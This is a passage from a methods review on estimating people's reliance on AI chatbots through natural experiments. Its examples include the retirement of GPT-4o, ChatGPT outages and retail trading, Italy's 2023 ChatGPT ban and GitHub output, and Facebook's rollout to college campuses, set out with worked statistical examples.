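A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of date matters. Suppose a distress score for GPT-4o's users averages 20 before the announcement, 26 during the 15 days of notice and 30 in the two weeks after the retirement.

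| Comparison | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period against the time before the announcement | +6 | The effect of the news while access continues |
| After the retirement against the notice period | +4 | The further effect of losing the model, on people already warned |
| After the retirement against the time before the announcement | +10 | The news and the loss together |

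All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Reporting +4 as the effect of the retirement would be a mistake, because users had already become 6 points more distressed knowing it was coming. This early response, called anticipation, distorts the period that a study uses as its baseline.

Advance notice can bias an interrupted time series in a less obvious way. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the 90 days before 13 February, the length of the earlier period that Do and colleagues use. Only the last 15 of those days fall after the announcement, but because they come at the end, they tilt the line upwards. The line then gives a projected score of about 23.5 for 13 February instead of 20, so the estimated jump is 6.5 when the true total is 10. The simplest remedy is to end the earlier period on 28 January and treat the notice period separately. The researcher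 must then project the old trend further ahead, which makes the estimate less certain.

Even 28 January may be too late. Users who had been through August knew that OpenAI could take the model away, so some may have moved to another one in the autumn. Early departures also make the final event look milder, because those people were no longer using the model when it happened.

The August and February removals affected different people as well. By late January only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. These people had chosen an old model over newer ones, so they were probably much more attached to it than the average user had been in August. If each of their distress scores rose by 10 points, the average for all daily users would rise by only 0.01 points. A study of the February retirement therefore has to identify the model's remaining users, and its result will apply only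 to them. Some may still have had access to the model, since OpenAI kept it available through its API.

Many changes are harder to date than this one. Some users of Chai learned of a new limit only when they hit it, and the company explained it later, so each user effectively had a separate starting date. If a company extends a change to a tenth of its users each day, a sudden 10-point effect on each user will appear in the average as a rise of 1 point a day. A researcher who assumed a single date would find a change in slope, although each user had experienced a change in level. Do and colleagues assign one starting date to each disruption and do not model its announcement, rollback or restoration separately, which they list as a limitation.

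### When users can switch to another service

The more users switch to another service during an outage at one company, the more the outage understates what they would lose without any AI. Suppose a worker loses 30 minutes when no chatbot is available for a morning. When one service fails, 60% of its users switch to another and lose 5 minutes, while the rest lose the full 30. The average loss is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 minutes. That is a fair estimate of what people lose when that company's service fails, but half of what they would lose without AI.

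The overlapping failures of 3 September 2026 should come closer to the full 30 minutes, and their cause looks promising for a natural experiment. Construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line to SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, according to 杨 in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. SpaceX said that this took some Grok models offline and affected Anthropic and Google, which rent computing power from it. Claude and Grok may therefore have failed for the same reason, one unrelated to their users. No evidence so far connects the power disruption with OpenAI's routing error.

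Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status messages, lists the Claude incident as starting at 13:26 UTC and its effects as ending at 16:16. For the first 77 minutes, Claude's users could still turn to ChatGPT. The period of greatest interest, when both services were failing, lasted 34 minutes by OpenAI's times for the routing error and 78 minutes by the times in the status messages.

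It was also a partial failure. OpenAI's routing error locked out only some users, and Anthropic's notice named three Claude models, so some people may have been able to switch models without leaving the app. The overlap began at 7:43 a.m. in California, before many people there had started work, but at 10:43 a.m. in New York and mid-afternoon in London. A study of office work would do better to cover the US East Coast or Europe, using each person's local time.

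Another risk with overlapping outages is that when one chatbot fails, its users may crowd onto a rival and overload it, so that demand causes the second failure. The order of events on 3 September fits this, since Claude failed before ChatGPT, but OpenAI's explanation does not. A shared supplier is a better reason for two services to fail together. Notebookcheck (2026) warned readers that a second subscription protects them only if the two services do not share infrastructure, and suggested a small model on their own device as a more reliable backup. People who took that advice would keep some access to AI even if every major provider failed, so researchers should ask what participants used instead.

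### A checklist before looking at the outcome

- Find the company's own account of the cause, and check whether users' demand or complaints contributed to it.
- Record the announcement, start, rollout, restoration and end separately, with the time zone and the source of each.
- End the comparison period before the first public hint of the change.
- Confirm that use fell among the people in the study, preferably from logs.
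- List everything else that changed at the same time, including other products and holidays.
- Find out what people switched to, and decide whether the estimand is the loss of one service or of AI altogether.
- Fix the dates in writing before seeing the outcome data, so that the result can't influence which date looks right.

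## Short outages: comparing the same hours with and without the service

When a service fails for an hour or two, researchers can use a matched-window design, comparing those hours with the same hours on nearby days. Most examples come from stock markets, where every trade has a timestamp, so researchers can see changes within minutes.

### How a matched window works

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used 21 full outages of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 to study retail investors, people who trade with their own money.

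1. Keep the part of the outage that falls within trading hours. On Monday 20 March 2023, ChatGPT was down from 12:41 to 22:54 Eastern Time. US markets close at 16:00, which leaves 40 five-minute intervals.
2. For each stock, take the same 40 intervals on the previous five trading days, 13 to 17 March.
3. Drop any day on which the service was also failing. ChatGPT had another outage on 15 March, so four comparison days remain, or 160 intervals per stock.
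4. Subtract ordinary trading in each interval from trading during the outage.

Outages need to be compared with the same time of day on other days because trading volume changes through the day. A stock might have 65 retail trades between 12:45 and 12:50 on an ordinary day and 120 in the last five minutes before the close. If it has 61 and 112 in the same windows during an outage, trades have fallen by 4 and 8. A researcher who instead compared the outage with the quiet late morning of the same day might find that trading rose.

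A regression makes these subtractions for all the stocks and outages at once. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

Trading(i, t, p) = β × Outage(t, p) + γ × Controls(i, t) + firm(i) + slot(e, p) + error(i, t, p)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trading(i, t, p) | Retail trading in stock i on date t in five-minute interval p, counted in shares or in trades |
| Outage(t, p) | 1 if ChatGPT was down in that interval, 0 if it was not |
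| β | The average change in trading during an outage, which is what the study wants to know |
| Controls(i, t) | Recent returns, share price, company size, book-to-market ratio, volatility during the day and the number of analysts who follow the company; γ stands for their weights |
| firm(i) | A separate baseline for each company |
| slot(e, p) | A separate baseline for each five-minute slot of each outage e, shared by the outage day and its comparison days |
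| error(i, t, p) | Everything the other terms leave out |

Because of the slot baselines, β reflects only comparisons between the same time on different days, such as 12:45 on 20 March and 12:45 on the days before. The firm baselines are needed because the study leaves out intervals with few trades, so the mix of companies can differ between outage days and ordinary ones.

The final sample has 1,561,693 observations on 2,340 stocks, but they are not independent, because one piece of news can move thousands of stocks on the same afternoon. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, account for this by allowing observations from the same day to be correlated. The precision of the result therefore depends much more on the number of outages, which is 21, than on the number of observations.

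### What happened to trading

During the outages, retail investors traded 5.6% fewer shares and made 6.3% fewer trades. For a typical stock, that is about 4 fewer than the usual 65 trades in five minutes. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 10% for the fall in shares traded, so the evidence that trading fell is much stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

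Xiaoxue He repeated the analysis excluding companies that had news on the day of an outage, four outages that coincided with major economic announcements, outages shorter than 30 minutes, or outages that began before 10 a.m. The fall in shares traded barely changed in any of these versions. A placebo test then moved each outage to the previous day, when ChatGPT was working, and showed no statistically significant fall, as expected if the outages caused the original one.

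The placebo result is only partly reassuring. Both of its estimates were negative, and the one for the number of trades had a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −1.64, compared with −2.40 for the real outages. Since every comparison day comes before the outage, a gradual decline in trading would produce this pattern even if ChatGPT had no effect. The comparison week for 20 March was also the first full week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. If trading was unusually heavy that week and then eased, the return to normal would look like an effect of the outage.

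A matched window also doesn't separate the effect of an outage from the effect of a generally quiet day. One way to correct for this is to use the hours before the outage. For example, if a stock normally has 100 trades in the morning and 80 in the afternoon, but has 95 and 71 on a day when ChatGPT fails in the afternoon, the matched window shows an 11% fall for the afternoon. But trading was already 5% below normal in the morning, when ChatGPT was working. Reducing the normal afternoon figure by the same 5% gives an expected 76 trades, and the fall from 76 to 71 is under 7%.

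Other choices probably make the estimate too small. The study excludes intervals with fewer than ten retail trades, so if an outage cuts a stock's trades from 12 to 9, the interval is left out instead of counting as a fall. The study also controls for volatility, which it finds is lower during outages. Controlling for something the outage changes can hide part of the effect.

An earlier study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), found that total trading, by institutions as well as individuals, fell significantly during eight major outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Lee's interview with Cheng, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the decline at roughly 6% of average volume, while Chong's article based on an interview with Lin, *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10%.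 The lower figure is the more cautious one to use, and it is close to the later result for retail investors. That result only partly confirms the earlier finding, though, because Xiaoxue He's sample includes at least eight outages from the same months and the two studies probably share many events.

The timing of the decline and the companies it affected most are better evidence of the outages' effect than the size of the decline. According to Chong, trading fell markedly only about 30 minutes after an outage began. This suggests that investors used ChatGPT to decide what to trade, not to place orders. The delay also makes it less likely that the day was simply quiet, since trading would then usually have been low before the outage too. Cheng and colleagues found a larger decline for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, giving investors more to read, and for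 companies with more institutional owners that buy and sell quickly.

### Whether the lost trading was worth having

Lower trading volume during outages shows that investors relied on ChatGPT, but not that it helped them. Both studies found that prices swung less during outages and that individual trades moved prices less. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to fewer people trading on real information, whereas Xiaoxue He thinks investors were less likely to make the same mistake at once because they had stopped consulting the same chatbot.

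Some direct evidence suggests that ChatGPT makes investors behave more alike. A single common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market on ordinary days and 11.4% during outages. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% during outages, while company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%.

Later price movements can help decide between the two interpretations. The price should fall and stay down if investors sell because they have learned something true, but recover if they are overreacting together. Xiaoxue He found that the price effect of heavy retail selling tended to reverse within three to five days, and that the reversal was weaker when the selling took place during an outage. But the difference was only weakly significant after three days and not significant after five, and the argument is based only on selling. By contrast, *Does generative AI facilitate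 investor Trading?* reports that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also reports signs that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages.

Both could be right, since ChatGPT may help professionals digest a company announcement and also lead amateurs to sell the same stocks together. Lee quotes Cheng as saying that the efficiency gain was based on a relatively small number of people using ChatGPT to trade and might not last once everybody did.

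Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic extended the design to Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT in *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026). Their study, as LeCompte describes it in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, covers March 2023 to November 2025. They focus on outages that coincided with company news and continued past the close of the New York Stock Exchange, and they compare each stock's daily return with that of a portfolio of similar stocks. They also separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several, which offers a way to measure switching between chatbots. For example, if the response to news weakened by 2% when one chatbot failed and by 8% when several failed, most of the people affected by a single failure would probably have found another chatbot.

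The wider design depends on complete outage records, because a missed outage puts hours without the service into the comparison group and makes the estimated effect too small. Xiaoxue He considered a parallel analysis of Gemini and Claude but judged that neither had a complete and reliable public incident history.

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, used outages to check a result about hedge funds. To estimate how much a fund relied on AI, they had ChatGPT answer questions about companies from transcripts of calls with investors, then measured how much better its answers explained the fund's trades than ordinary financial data did alone. Funds that appeared to rely more on AI earned annual returns 3 to 5 percentage points higher after adjusting for risk, though another version of the paper gives 2 to 4. If AI caused the higher returns, the advantage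 should shrink when ChatGPT fails more often, and they found that it did.

The outage test is helpful because funds that adopt AI may simply be better run, but a well-run fund should not suffer particularly when ChatGPT is down. However, the 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 took up only about 35 trading hours, or roughly 1% of the total. So little lost time seems unlikely to noticeably reduce a fund's returns, unless the outages came when the funds most needed ChatGPT.

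### From the average to the users

An outage study of the whole market averages people who lost ChatGPT with people who never used it. To find the effect on users, we need to know how much of the trading is normally theirs. Let s be the users' share of normal trading volume, U the percentage change in their trading during an outage, and N the percentage change in everyone else's. Then:

total change = s × U + (1 − s) × N

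If non-users trade as usual, N is zero and U is the total change divided by s. If users normally account for 20% of volume and total volume falls by 6%, their trading fell by 6% ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

| Users' normal share of volume | Fall in their trading if total volume falls 6% | Fall in their trading if total volume falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 15% | 25% |

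Nobody's trading can fall by more than 100%. So if non-users did not change their behaviour, a 6% fall in total volume means that ChatGPT users' share of normal trading, s, was at least 6%.

That condition is doubtful in a market, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. When users stay away, some non-users lose the person they would have traded with. If non-users' trading falls by 2%, that accounts for 1.6 points of the 6% fall, and the users' fall is 4.4 ÷ 0.20 = 22% instead of 30%. If non-users step in and trade 1% more, the users' fall is 34%.

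The share must also be a share of trading volume during the hours studied. Xiaoxue He cites surveys in which over 40% of retail investors say they use generative AI to inform their investment decisions. Dividing the 5.6% fall by 0.40 gives a 14% fall among users, but this treats someone who asks one question a year like someone who consults ChatGPT before every trade. It also counts users of any AI tool as ChatGPT users. If the people affected by the outage that afternoon account for only 10% of retail trading, their trading fell by 56%.

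Even a correct figure for how much less users traded during an outage is an average that includes those who switched to another chatbot. A 30% fall could mean that every user traded 30% less, or that half switched and traded as much as before while the other half traded 60% less. Trading records can't be used to distinguish these cases because they don't include which chatbot, if any, each person was using.

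### Following people to their substitutes

Researchers can measure switching directly if they have logs of everything people do on their devices. The best example comes from 4 October 2021, when a faulty command during maintenance took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours.

Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, a doctoral thesis, studies the outage in a chapter written with Dominik Rehse. Market-research companies had paid 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain to install software that recorded which app or web page they had open. The researchers compared each person's use during the outage with the same person's use at the same time of day and on the same day of the week, over the previous four weeks and the week after. They then calculated a substitution rate:

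substitution rate = extra minutes on another service ÷ minutes lost on Meta's services

If people lose 20 minutes on Meta's services and spend 10 more on YouTube, the rate is 10/20, or 0.5. This is the same kind of division as in the stock-market example, except that the researchers measured the denominator instead of assuming it. They calculated the rate with an instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the changes in Meta use that the outage caused.

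Very little of the lost time went to close substitutes. For each minute lost on Meta's services, Americans spent an extra 0.07 minutes on other social media and 0.06 on other messaging services. In Spain, where WhatsApp is much more important, both figures were about 0.11. Over the six hours, people's total device use fell by 19.1 minutes in the United States and 6.3 minutes in Spain.

In the United States, total device time fell by 1.3 minutes for every minute lost on Meta. Valet suggests that Meta's notifications normally draw people to their phones, where they then do other things. Some apps also failed because their users sign in through Facebook. AI outages have the same complication because other companies build products on the same models. A failure at OpenAI can take down a writing tool or a customer-service system along with the chatbot, and the estimate then measures the loss of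 all of them.

The logs have their own flaw because they count an app as in use whenever it is open, and people kept opening WhatsApp to see whether it was back. In logs from 400 phones, Murmuras' *Changes in smartphone app use during the global Facebook outage* found that time in WhatsApp fell by only 62% during the evening of the outage, although the service was not working. Counting failed attempts as use understates the loss and so inflates the substitution rate. The American figures imply that recorded Meta time fell by about 14.5 minutes. If another 3 minutes of recorded use were failed attempts, the true loss was 17.5 minutes, and device time fell by 1.1 minutes per minute lost instead of 1.3.

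Percentages can also exaggerate switching. In the same phone logs, use of Telegram rose by 366% and text messaging by 404% compared with the previous working week. These increases were large because people had hardly used the alternatives before. Murmuras found that people still spent more time in WhatsApp, even though it was down, than in Telegram, Signal and text messages combined.

In the thesis, people who already used an alternative switched roughly ten times as much as those who used only Meta's services. If the same is true of chatbots, an outage mostly hurts people who have only ever used one, and a study should record which services people had used before the failure. Switching also took time. Americans barely increased their use of other social media in the first three hours of the outage, but in the next three they spent about 0.12 extra minutes there for each minute lost on Meta.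 A one-hour chatbot outage may therefore reveal little about where people would go if the service closed for good.

Some people did not fully return after the outage. Over the next four weeks, Meta's share of device time fell among its heaviest users relative to its lightest, and this relative decline grew each week. In the United States, most of the lost time went to TikTok and Snapchat. An outage may have a lasting effect by making people try something new. The four-week decline is less certain than the comparison of hours, because people classed as heavy users from one month's logs tend to drift back towards the average even without an outage.

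Switching between chatbots should be easier than leaving WhatsApp because users don't need their friends to switch too. The small substitution rates of 2021 are therefore a poor forecast for AI, although the same method applies well.

### Programmers who wait and programmers who cannot continue

The closest outage study of programmers covers an unusual group, people who write automated trading programs for blockchains. *AIDA* (2026) assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and matched it with public trading records from Ethereum and Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. On Base, the number of new programs that operators released themselves fell to 0.76 of its normal level (interval 0.59 to 0.99) during hours when OpenAI's services were down.

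The study's best feature is its comparison within the same hours. Programs that were already running do not need a chatbot, and their trading did not change during outages. Neither did the number of programs that other software created automatically. Both should have fallen too if the market had just been quiet. A stock-market study could make the same check on trades that no person decides on at the time, such as scheduled purchases by pension funds.

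A programmer who stops work during an outage may have lost the ability to write code alone, or may be waiting because they expect the service to be back soon. Either way, they stop releasing programs, so *AIDA*'s figure of 0.76 is evidence of reliance but not of dependence.

Extending the window beyond the end of the outage would help somewhat to separate delayed work from lost work. If 24 programs are missing during the outage and 24 extra ones appear the next day, the outage only delayed the work. On Base, there was no sign of such a quick recovery after the longest outages. Two days after an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing new trading programs was 12% below normal, with an interval from 2% to 22%. The outage may have left programs due for release that day unfinished. However, the more days researchers check, the more likely they are to find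 a dip on one of them by chance.

Comparing outages over several years would not isolate lost skill either. Suppose output falls by 5% during a typical outage in 2023 and by 15% in 2026. Programmers may have forgotten how to work without AI, but more of them may also be using it, or the tools may have improved so much that losing them reduces output more. To measure lost skill, a researcher would have to test directly what people can do without AI. Italy's ban on ChatGPT interrupted programmers' access for longer than any outage.

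### Students and wellbeing

There are anecdotes about students but apparently no outage studies of this kind. When ChatGPT failed in July 2023, users complained that they could not do their homework (Confino, 2023). A university could use its existing records to compare how many assignments students submitted during an outage with the number submitted during the same hours of other weeks, and to check whether deadlines or marks changed. Courses that ban AI would be a useful placebo group if students obey the ban.

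Studies of wellbeing are lacking too. The closest is *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, which describes frustration, humour and anxiety in Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, but does not estimate the outage's effect on how people felt. A proper test would need people who were already answering questions about their mood several times a day when the service failed. People asked only afterwards would know what the researcher was looking for and might remember the outage as worse than it was.

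Such a study would also need to be very large or carefully targeted. Pew's figure of 4% implies that about 200 of 5,000 ordinary adults would use chatbots for companionship. If one in ten of them would have opened their chatbot during a particular three-hour outage, the outage would affect only 20 people, and fewer if it hit just one of several companion apps. Recruiting only companion users would make the sample large enough, but the study would still measure only the effects of a few hours without a companion that most users would expect back by the evening.

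## Bans and age limits: difference-in-differences

A ban can last for weeks, during which people's work and moods change for many reasons besides the missing service. Comparing users only with their own past is therefore much riskier than it is for a short outage. But a ban usually covers one country or one age group, so difference-in-differences uses people who still have the service as a comparison group. How they change over the same weeks suggests what would have happened without the ban.

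### How the estimate works

In this invented example, one country bans a chatbot for a month and its neighbours do not. The figures are the average number of tasks a programmer finishes in a month.

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Neighbouring countries | 24 | 23 | −1 |

Estimated effect = (17 − 20) − (23 − 24) = −2

The neighbours finished one task fewer without any ban, perhaps because of a holiday, so programmers in the first country would probably have gone from 20 to 19. They finished 17, so the estimated effect of the ban is two fewer tasks. The neighbours' higher starting level doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only the changes.

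This result depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can check that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. They usually draw an event-study plot, which shows the gap between the groups in each period minus the gap in the last period before the event. In the example, the last gap before the ban was −4. If the gap had also been −4 in every earlier month, the earlier points would all be at zero. If the gap had gone from −1 to −2 to −3 to −4, the points would be at 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gap would then probably have reached −5 without the ban, so only one of the two lost tasks would be due to the ban.

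A flat line before the event is reassuring, but the groups could still have diverged that month for some other reason. The earlier estimates may also be too imprecise to reveal a modest slope. If people knew the ban was coming, they may have changed their behaviour during the plot's baseline period.

The result can also depend on whether changes are measured in absolute numbers or percentages. Suppose the comparison group goes from 40 tasks to 44 while the affected group goes from 10 to 12. The affected group gained 2 tasks when it was expected to gain 4, so it fell short. But if it was expected to match the comparison group's 10% growth, it would have reached only 11, so it did better than expected. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that trends that are parallel on one scale usually aren't on another, and argues that the method is more credible when the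 groups start at similar levels.

### Italy's ban and its programmers

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority found that it broke privacy law. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. The ban makes a good natural experiment because it came without warning and for reasons unrelated to how Italians were using the chatbot.

The first study of the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared about 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban.

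The 50% fall applies only to developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and only to whether they published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to install) on a given day. On an average day 2.4% did so, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample had roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so the fall amounts to about 23 missing releases over two days, counting at most one per developer per day. The standard error implies a confidence interval from roughly a 10% fall to a 90% fall.

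Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in these developers' other activity, among developers who listed no organisation, or over the next three working days. Of the 16 estimates of the ban's effect in the main results, only the result above was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 56%.

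Their second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first and reached a different conclusion. It covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries, and compares the four working days from 3 to 6 April with the same weekdays a week earlier. It also splits users by experience, based on whether they opened their GitHub accounts before 2017.

| Outcome on a given day | Less experienced users | Experienced users |
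|---|---|---|
| Did any productive work on GitHub | +1.9 points (average 23.4%) | −0.8 points (average 22.9%) |
| Share of proposed edits that project owners accepted | +1.2 points (average 2.6%) | −0.3 points (average 4.7%) |
| Closed an issue, such as a reported bug | −0.2 points (average 0.9%) | −0.8 points (average 2.0%) |

The increase in accepted edits among less experienced users is the strongest of these results, and it remains significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Their increase in productive work and the experienced users' fall in closed issues are both weak, and neither is significant after the correction. Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on the amount of work.

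The two versions differ mainly because they measure different things. The first version's main result is about releases, which are so rare that a couple of dozen can halve the rate, while the second's is about everyday work and accepted edits. The second version also divides developers differently and includes over four times as many. Still, the results partly agree. When the first version divided developers by account age, releases fell more among those with older accounts, so in both versions the ban hurt experienced developers more.

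The authors suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they couldn't easily recognise or fix. If so, these users were not relying on it in the sense used here, because their work improved without it. But they may also have worked longer, since the number of hours in which they were active on GitHub rose by about 16%. The rise is hard to interpret, because someone who gets more done will tend to have activity recorded in more hours of the day.

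The second version has some good checks. The week of the ban led up to Easter, so it repeats the analysis for the week before Easter in 2022, when there was no ban, and does not find the same pattern. It also compares Italians with foreigners working on the same projects, and finds that experienced Italians' output fell by about a fifth, a drop the main analysis had not detected.

Both versions end within two weeks of the ban, so neither can show whether programmers gradually recovered skills they had stopped using. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares GitHub users in Italy with those in France or Portugal and estimates the effects of the ban and of its lifting separately. The two estimates help rule out coincidence, because an unrelated change that looked like an effect of the ban at the start of April would have to reverse at the end of the month to look like an effect of lifting it.

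### Companies and financial analysts

Share prices moved much more than programmers' output. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. It classed companies in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI, because ChatGPT could help with more of their tasks. During the ban, shares in the exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted.

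Over half of that gap came from gains that the Italian companies missed. Elsewhere in Europe, exposed companies beat other companies by 4.7%, while in Italy they trailed by about 4%. The estimate therefore assumes that Italian technology shares would otherwise have risen as they did abroad. It also gives large companies more weight, so a few of them could strongly influence it.

Work lost during a month without ChatGPT can't plausibly explain a 9% fall in a company's value. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Share prices also showed no clear rebound after access returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors lost confidence in AI's prospects in Italy, perhaps because they expected more regulation. If that is right, the 9% fall reflects fear of future rules and is weak evidence of how much companies relied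 on ChatGPT that April. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

The results for financial analysts are more useful because the comparison is much tighter. The researchers used the country codes of office phone numbers to identify analysts working in Italy, then compared them with analysts in other countries who covered the same Italian company, so any news about the company affected both groups. Analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month, relative to the foreign analysts.

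The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on analysts and investors, and its abstract no longer mentions company values. It also adds the evidence the earlier version most lacked. Software for detecting AI-written text indicated that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, and the effects were larger among those whose earlier reports had looked more AI-assisted. Forecasts also became less accurate. These results are good evidence that some analysts already relied on ChatGPT four months after its release.

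### Evasion, and the problem of a single country

Many Italians tried to get round the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day of the ban, Google's 0-to-100 index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Use of a harder-to-block form of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was about 9% higher that week. Neither figure measures how many people got back into ChatGPT, and some employers prohibit both tools.

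People who evade the restriction shrink the estimated effect, as do people who never used ChatGPT. As with trading during outages, the effect on those who lost access is the average effect divided by their share of the sample.

Suppose 30% of the less experienced developers used ChatGPT and half of those users evaded the ban, so only 15% lost access. If those who lost access would otherwise have had an average chance of doing productive work on a given day, the overall rise of 1.9 points means that their chance rose by almost 13 points, from about 23% to 36%. That seems too large to be true for novices who had just lost a tool they chose to use. Either many more of the less experienced developers were using ChatGPT or something else contributed to the increase.

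The second version describes its estimates as a lower bound because some people evaded the ban. This assumes that evasion took no time or effort, but the first version attributed the fall in output to the time people spent finding a way round the ban. A developer who loses a morning to installing a VPN gets less done because of the ban, but may not have relied much on ChatGPT.

A more basic problem is that Italy was the only country with a ban. If a strike, a national conference or good weather changed what Italian developers did that week, difference-in-differences would attribute the change to the ban. Studying more developers does not help, since the same event affects all of them. The GitHub studies' standard errors leave out this risk because they treat each developer's deviation from the trend as independent of everyone else's. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with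 few treated units*, warn that standard methods can be unreliable in this situation, however large the total sample.

The second version's strongest result, a rise of 1.18 points in accepted edits with a standard error of 0.35, shows how much this could matter. Suppose each country's average also varies independently from week to week, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Including this variation for Italy, and the smaller variation in the average of the three comparison countries, raises the standard error to about 0.60 and leaves the result only just significant. Researchers could measure the actual variation from GitHub's records for ordinary weeks.

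One remedy is to pretend that each comparison country had the ban, estimate its "effect" in the same way, and see whether Italy's stands out. With only three comparison countries, Italy would have the largest change one time in four by chance, so the test could not reach the usual 5% threshold, which requires at least 20 countries including Italy. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) offers another test for cases with one affected group, and it allows some groups to be more variable than others.

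The analyst study has the same weakness, even though it compares people covering the same company. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy but not in France, so analysts in Italy had one fewer working day during the ban than those in Paris.

Researchers have also studied the same four-week ban repeatedly. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used it to study how many reviews consumers write. As more teams test outcomes on one event, some will find an effect by chance, and readers may hear mostly about those findings.

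### When the change reaches groups at different times

A staggered rollout reduces the single-country problem, because a coincidence would have to follow the change from group to group. But it creates a problem of its own for the standard regression:

Outcome(g, t) = group(g) + period(t) + β × Treated(g, t) + error(g, t)

Here group(g) is a baseline for each group, period(t) is a baseline for each period, and Treated is 1 once the change has reached the group. The coefficient β should be the effect of the change. However, the regression also compares groups that are just getting the change with groups that already have it. If the effect is still growing in the earlier groups, this can badly distort the estimate.

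Suppose an app raises students' anxiety by 2 points in its first term on a campus and by 6 in its second, and that nothing else affects anxiety.

| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early campus (app arrives in term 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late campus (app arrives in term 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between terms 1 and 2, the late campus is a fair comparison because it does not have the app yet. The estimate is (12 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 2, which is correct. Between terms 2 and 3, the late campus gets the app and the regression compares it with the early one. This gives (12 − 10) − (16 − 12) = −2, which wrongly implies that the app reduced anxiety. In this example the regression weights the two comparisons equally, so the overall estimate is zero, even though the app made students on both campuses more anxious.

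The usual remedy is to use one of several newer estimators that compare each group only with groups that have not yet had the change or never will. These can't estimate effects after every group has had the change, so they often cover a shorter period.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), the best-known study of this type, used both kinds of estimator. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges over the next two and a half years. Students needed a college email address to join, so the researchers knew roughly when each campus gained access. They linked these dates to a long-running health survey and analysed about 360,000 responses from 2000 to 2008.

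After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. This is equivalent to an estimated rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. It is also about 22% of the effect other studies have found for losing a job. The effect was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

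The choice of estimator matters in the event-study plot. The estimated effect grows over time with the newer methods but stays fairly flat after Facebook's arrival with the standard regression, as the campus example suggests it would.

This study estimates the effect of a service's *arrival*, rather than a ban, on students who had never had it. This is close to the take-up effect, which a removal study can't measure. The estimate also covers whole campuses, including students who did not join but whose friends did. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to leave a network miss this shared effect, as the TikTok pricing experiment showed. The survey did not ask who used Facebook, but about 85% of students at these colleges had an account by September 2005.

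Eckles accepts the general approach but doubts that the colleges were on parallel trends. Facebook went first to Harvard and other elite universities, and reached many community colleges last. Before Facebook existed, students at the first group of colleges reported worse mental health than students at the last group, by about as much as the estimated effect. The result also depends on these two groups. Without the first, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040) and is no longer significant.

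Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, because its students had been exposed to Facebook the longest and people at higher risk appeared to suffer more. Eckles answers that if those students were at higher risk to begin with, that is another reason to expect their mental health to follow a different trend. Both sides agree that the difference between 0.085 and 0.059 could easily be chance, so dropping the group does not refute the finding.

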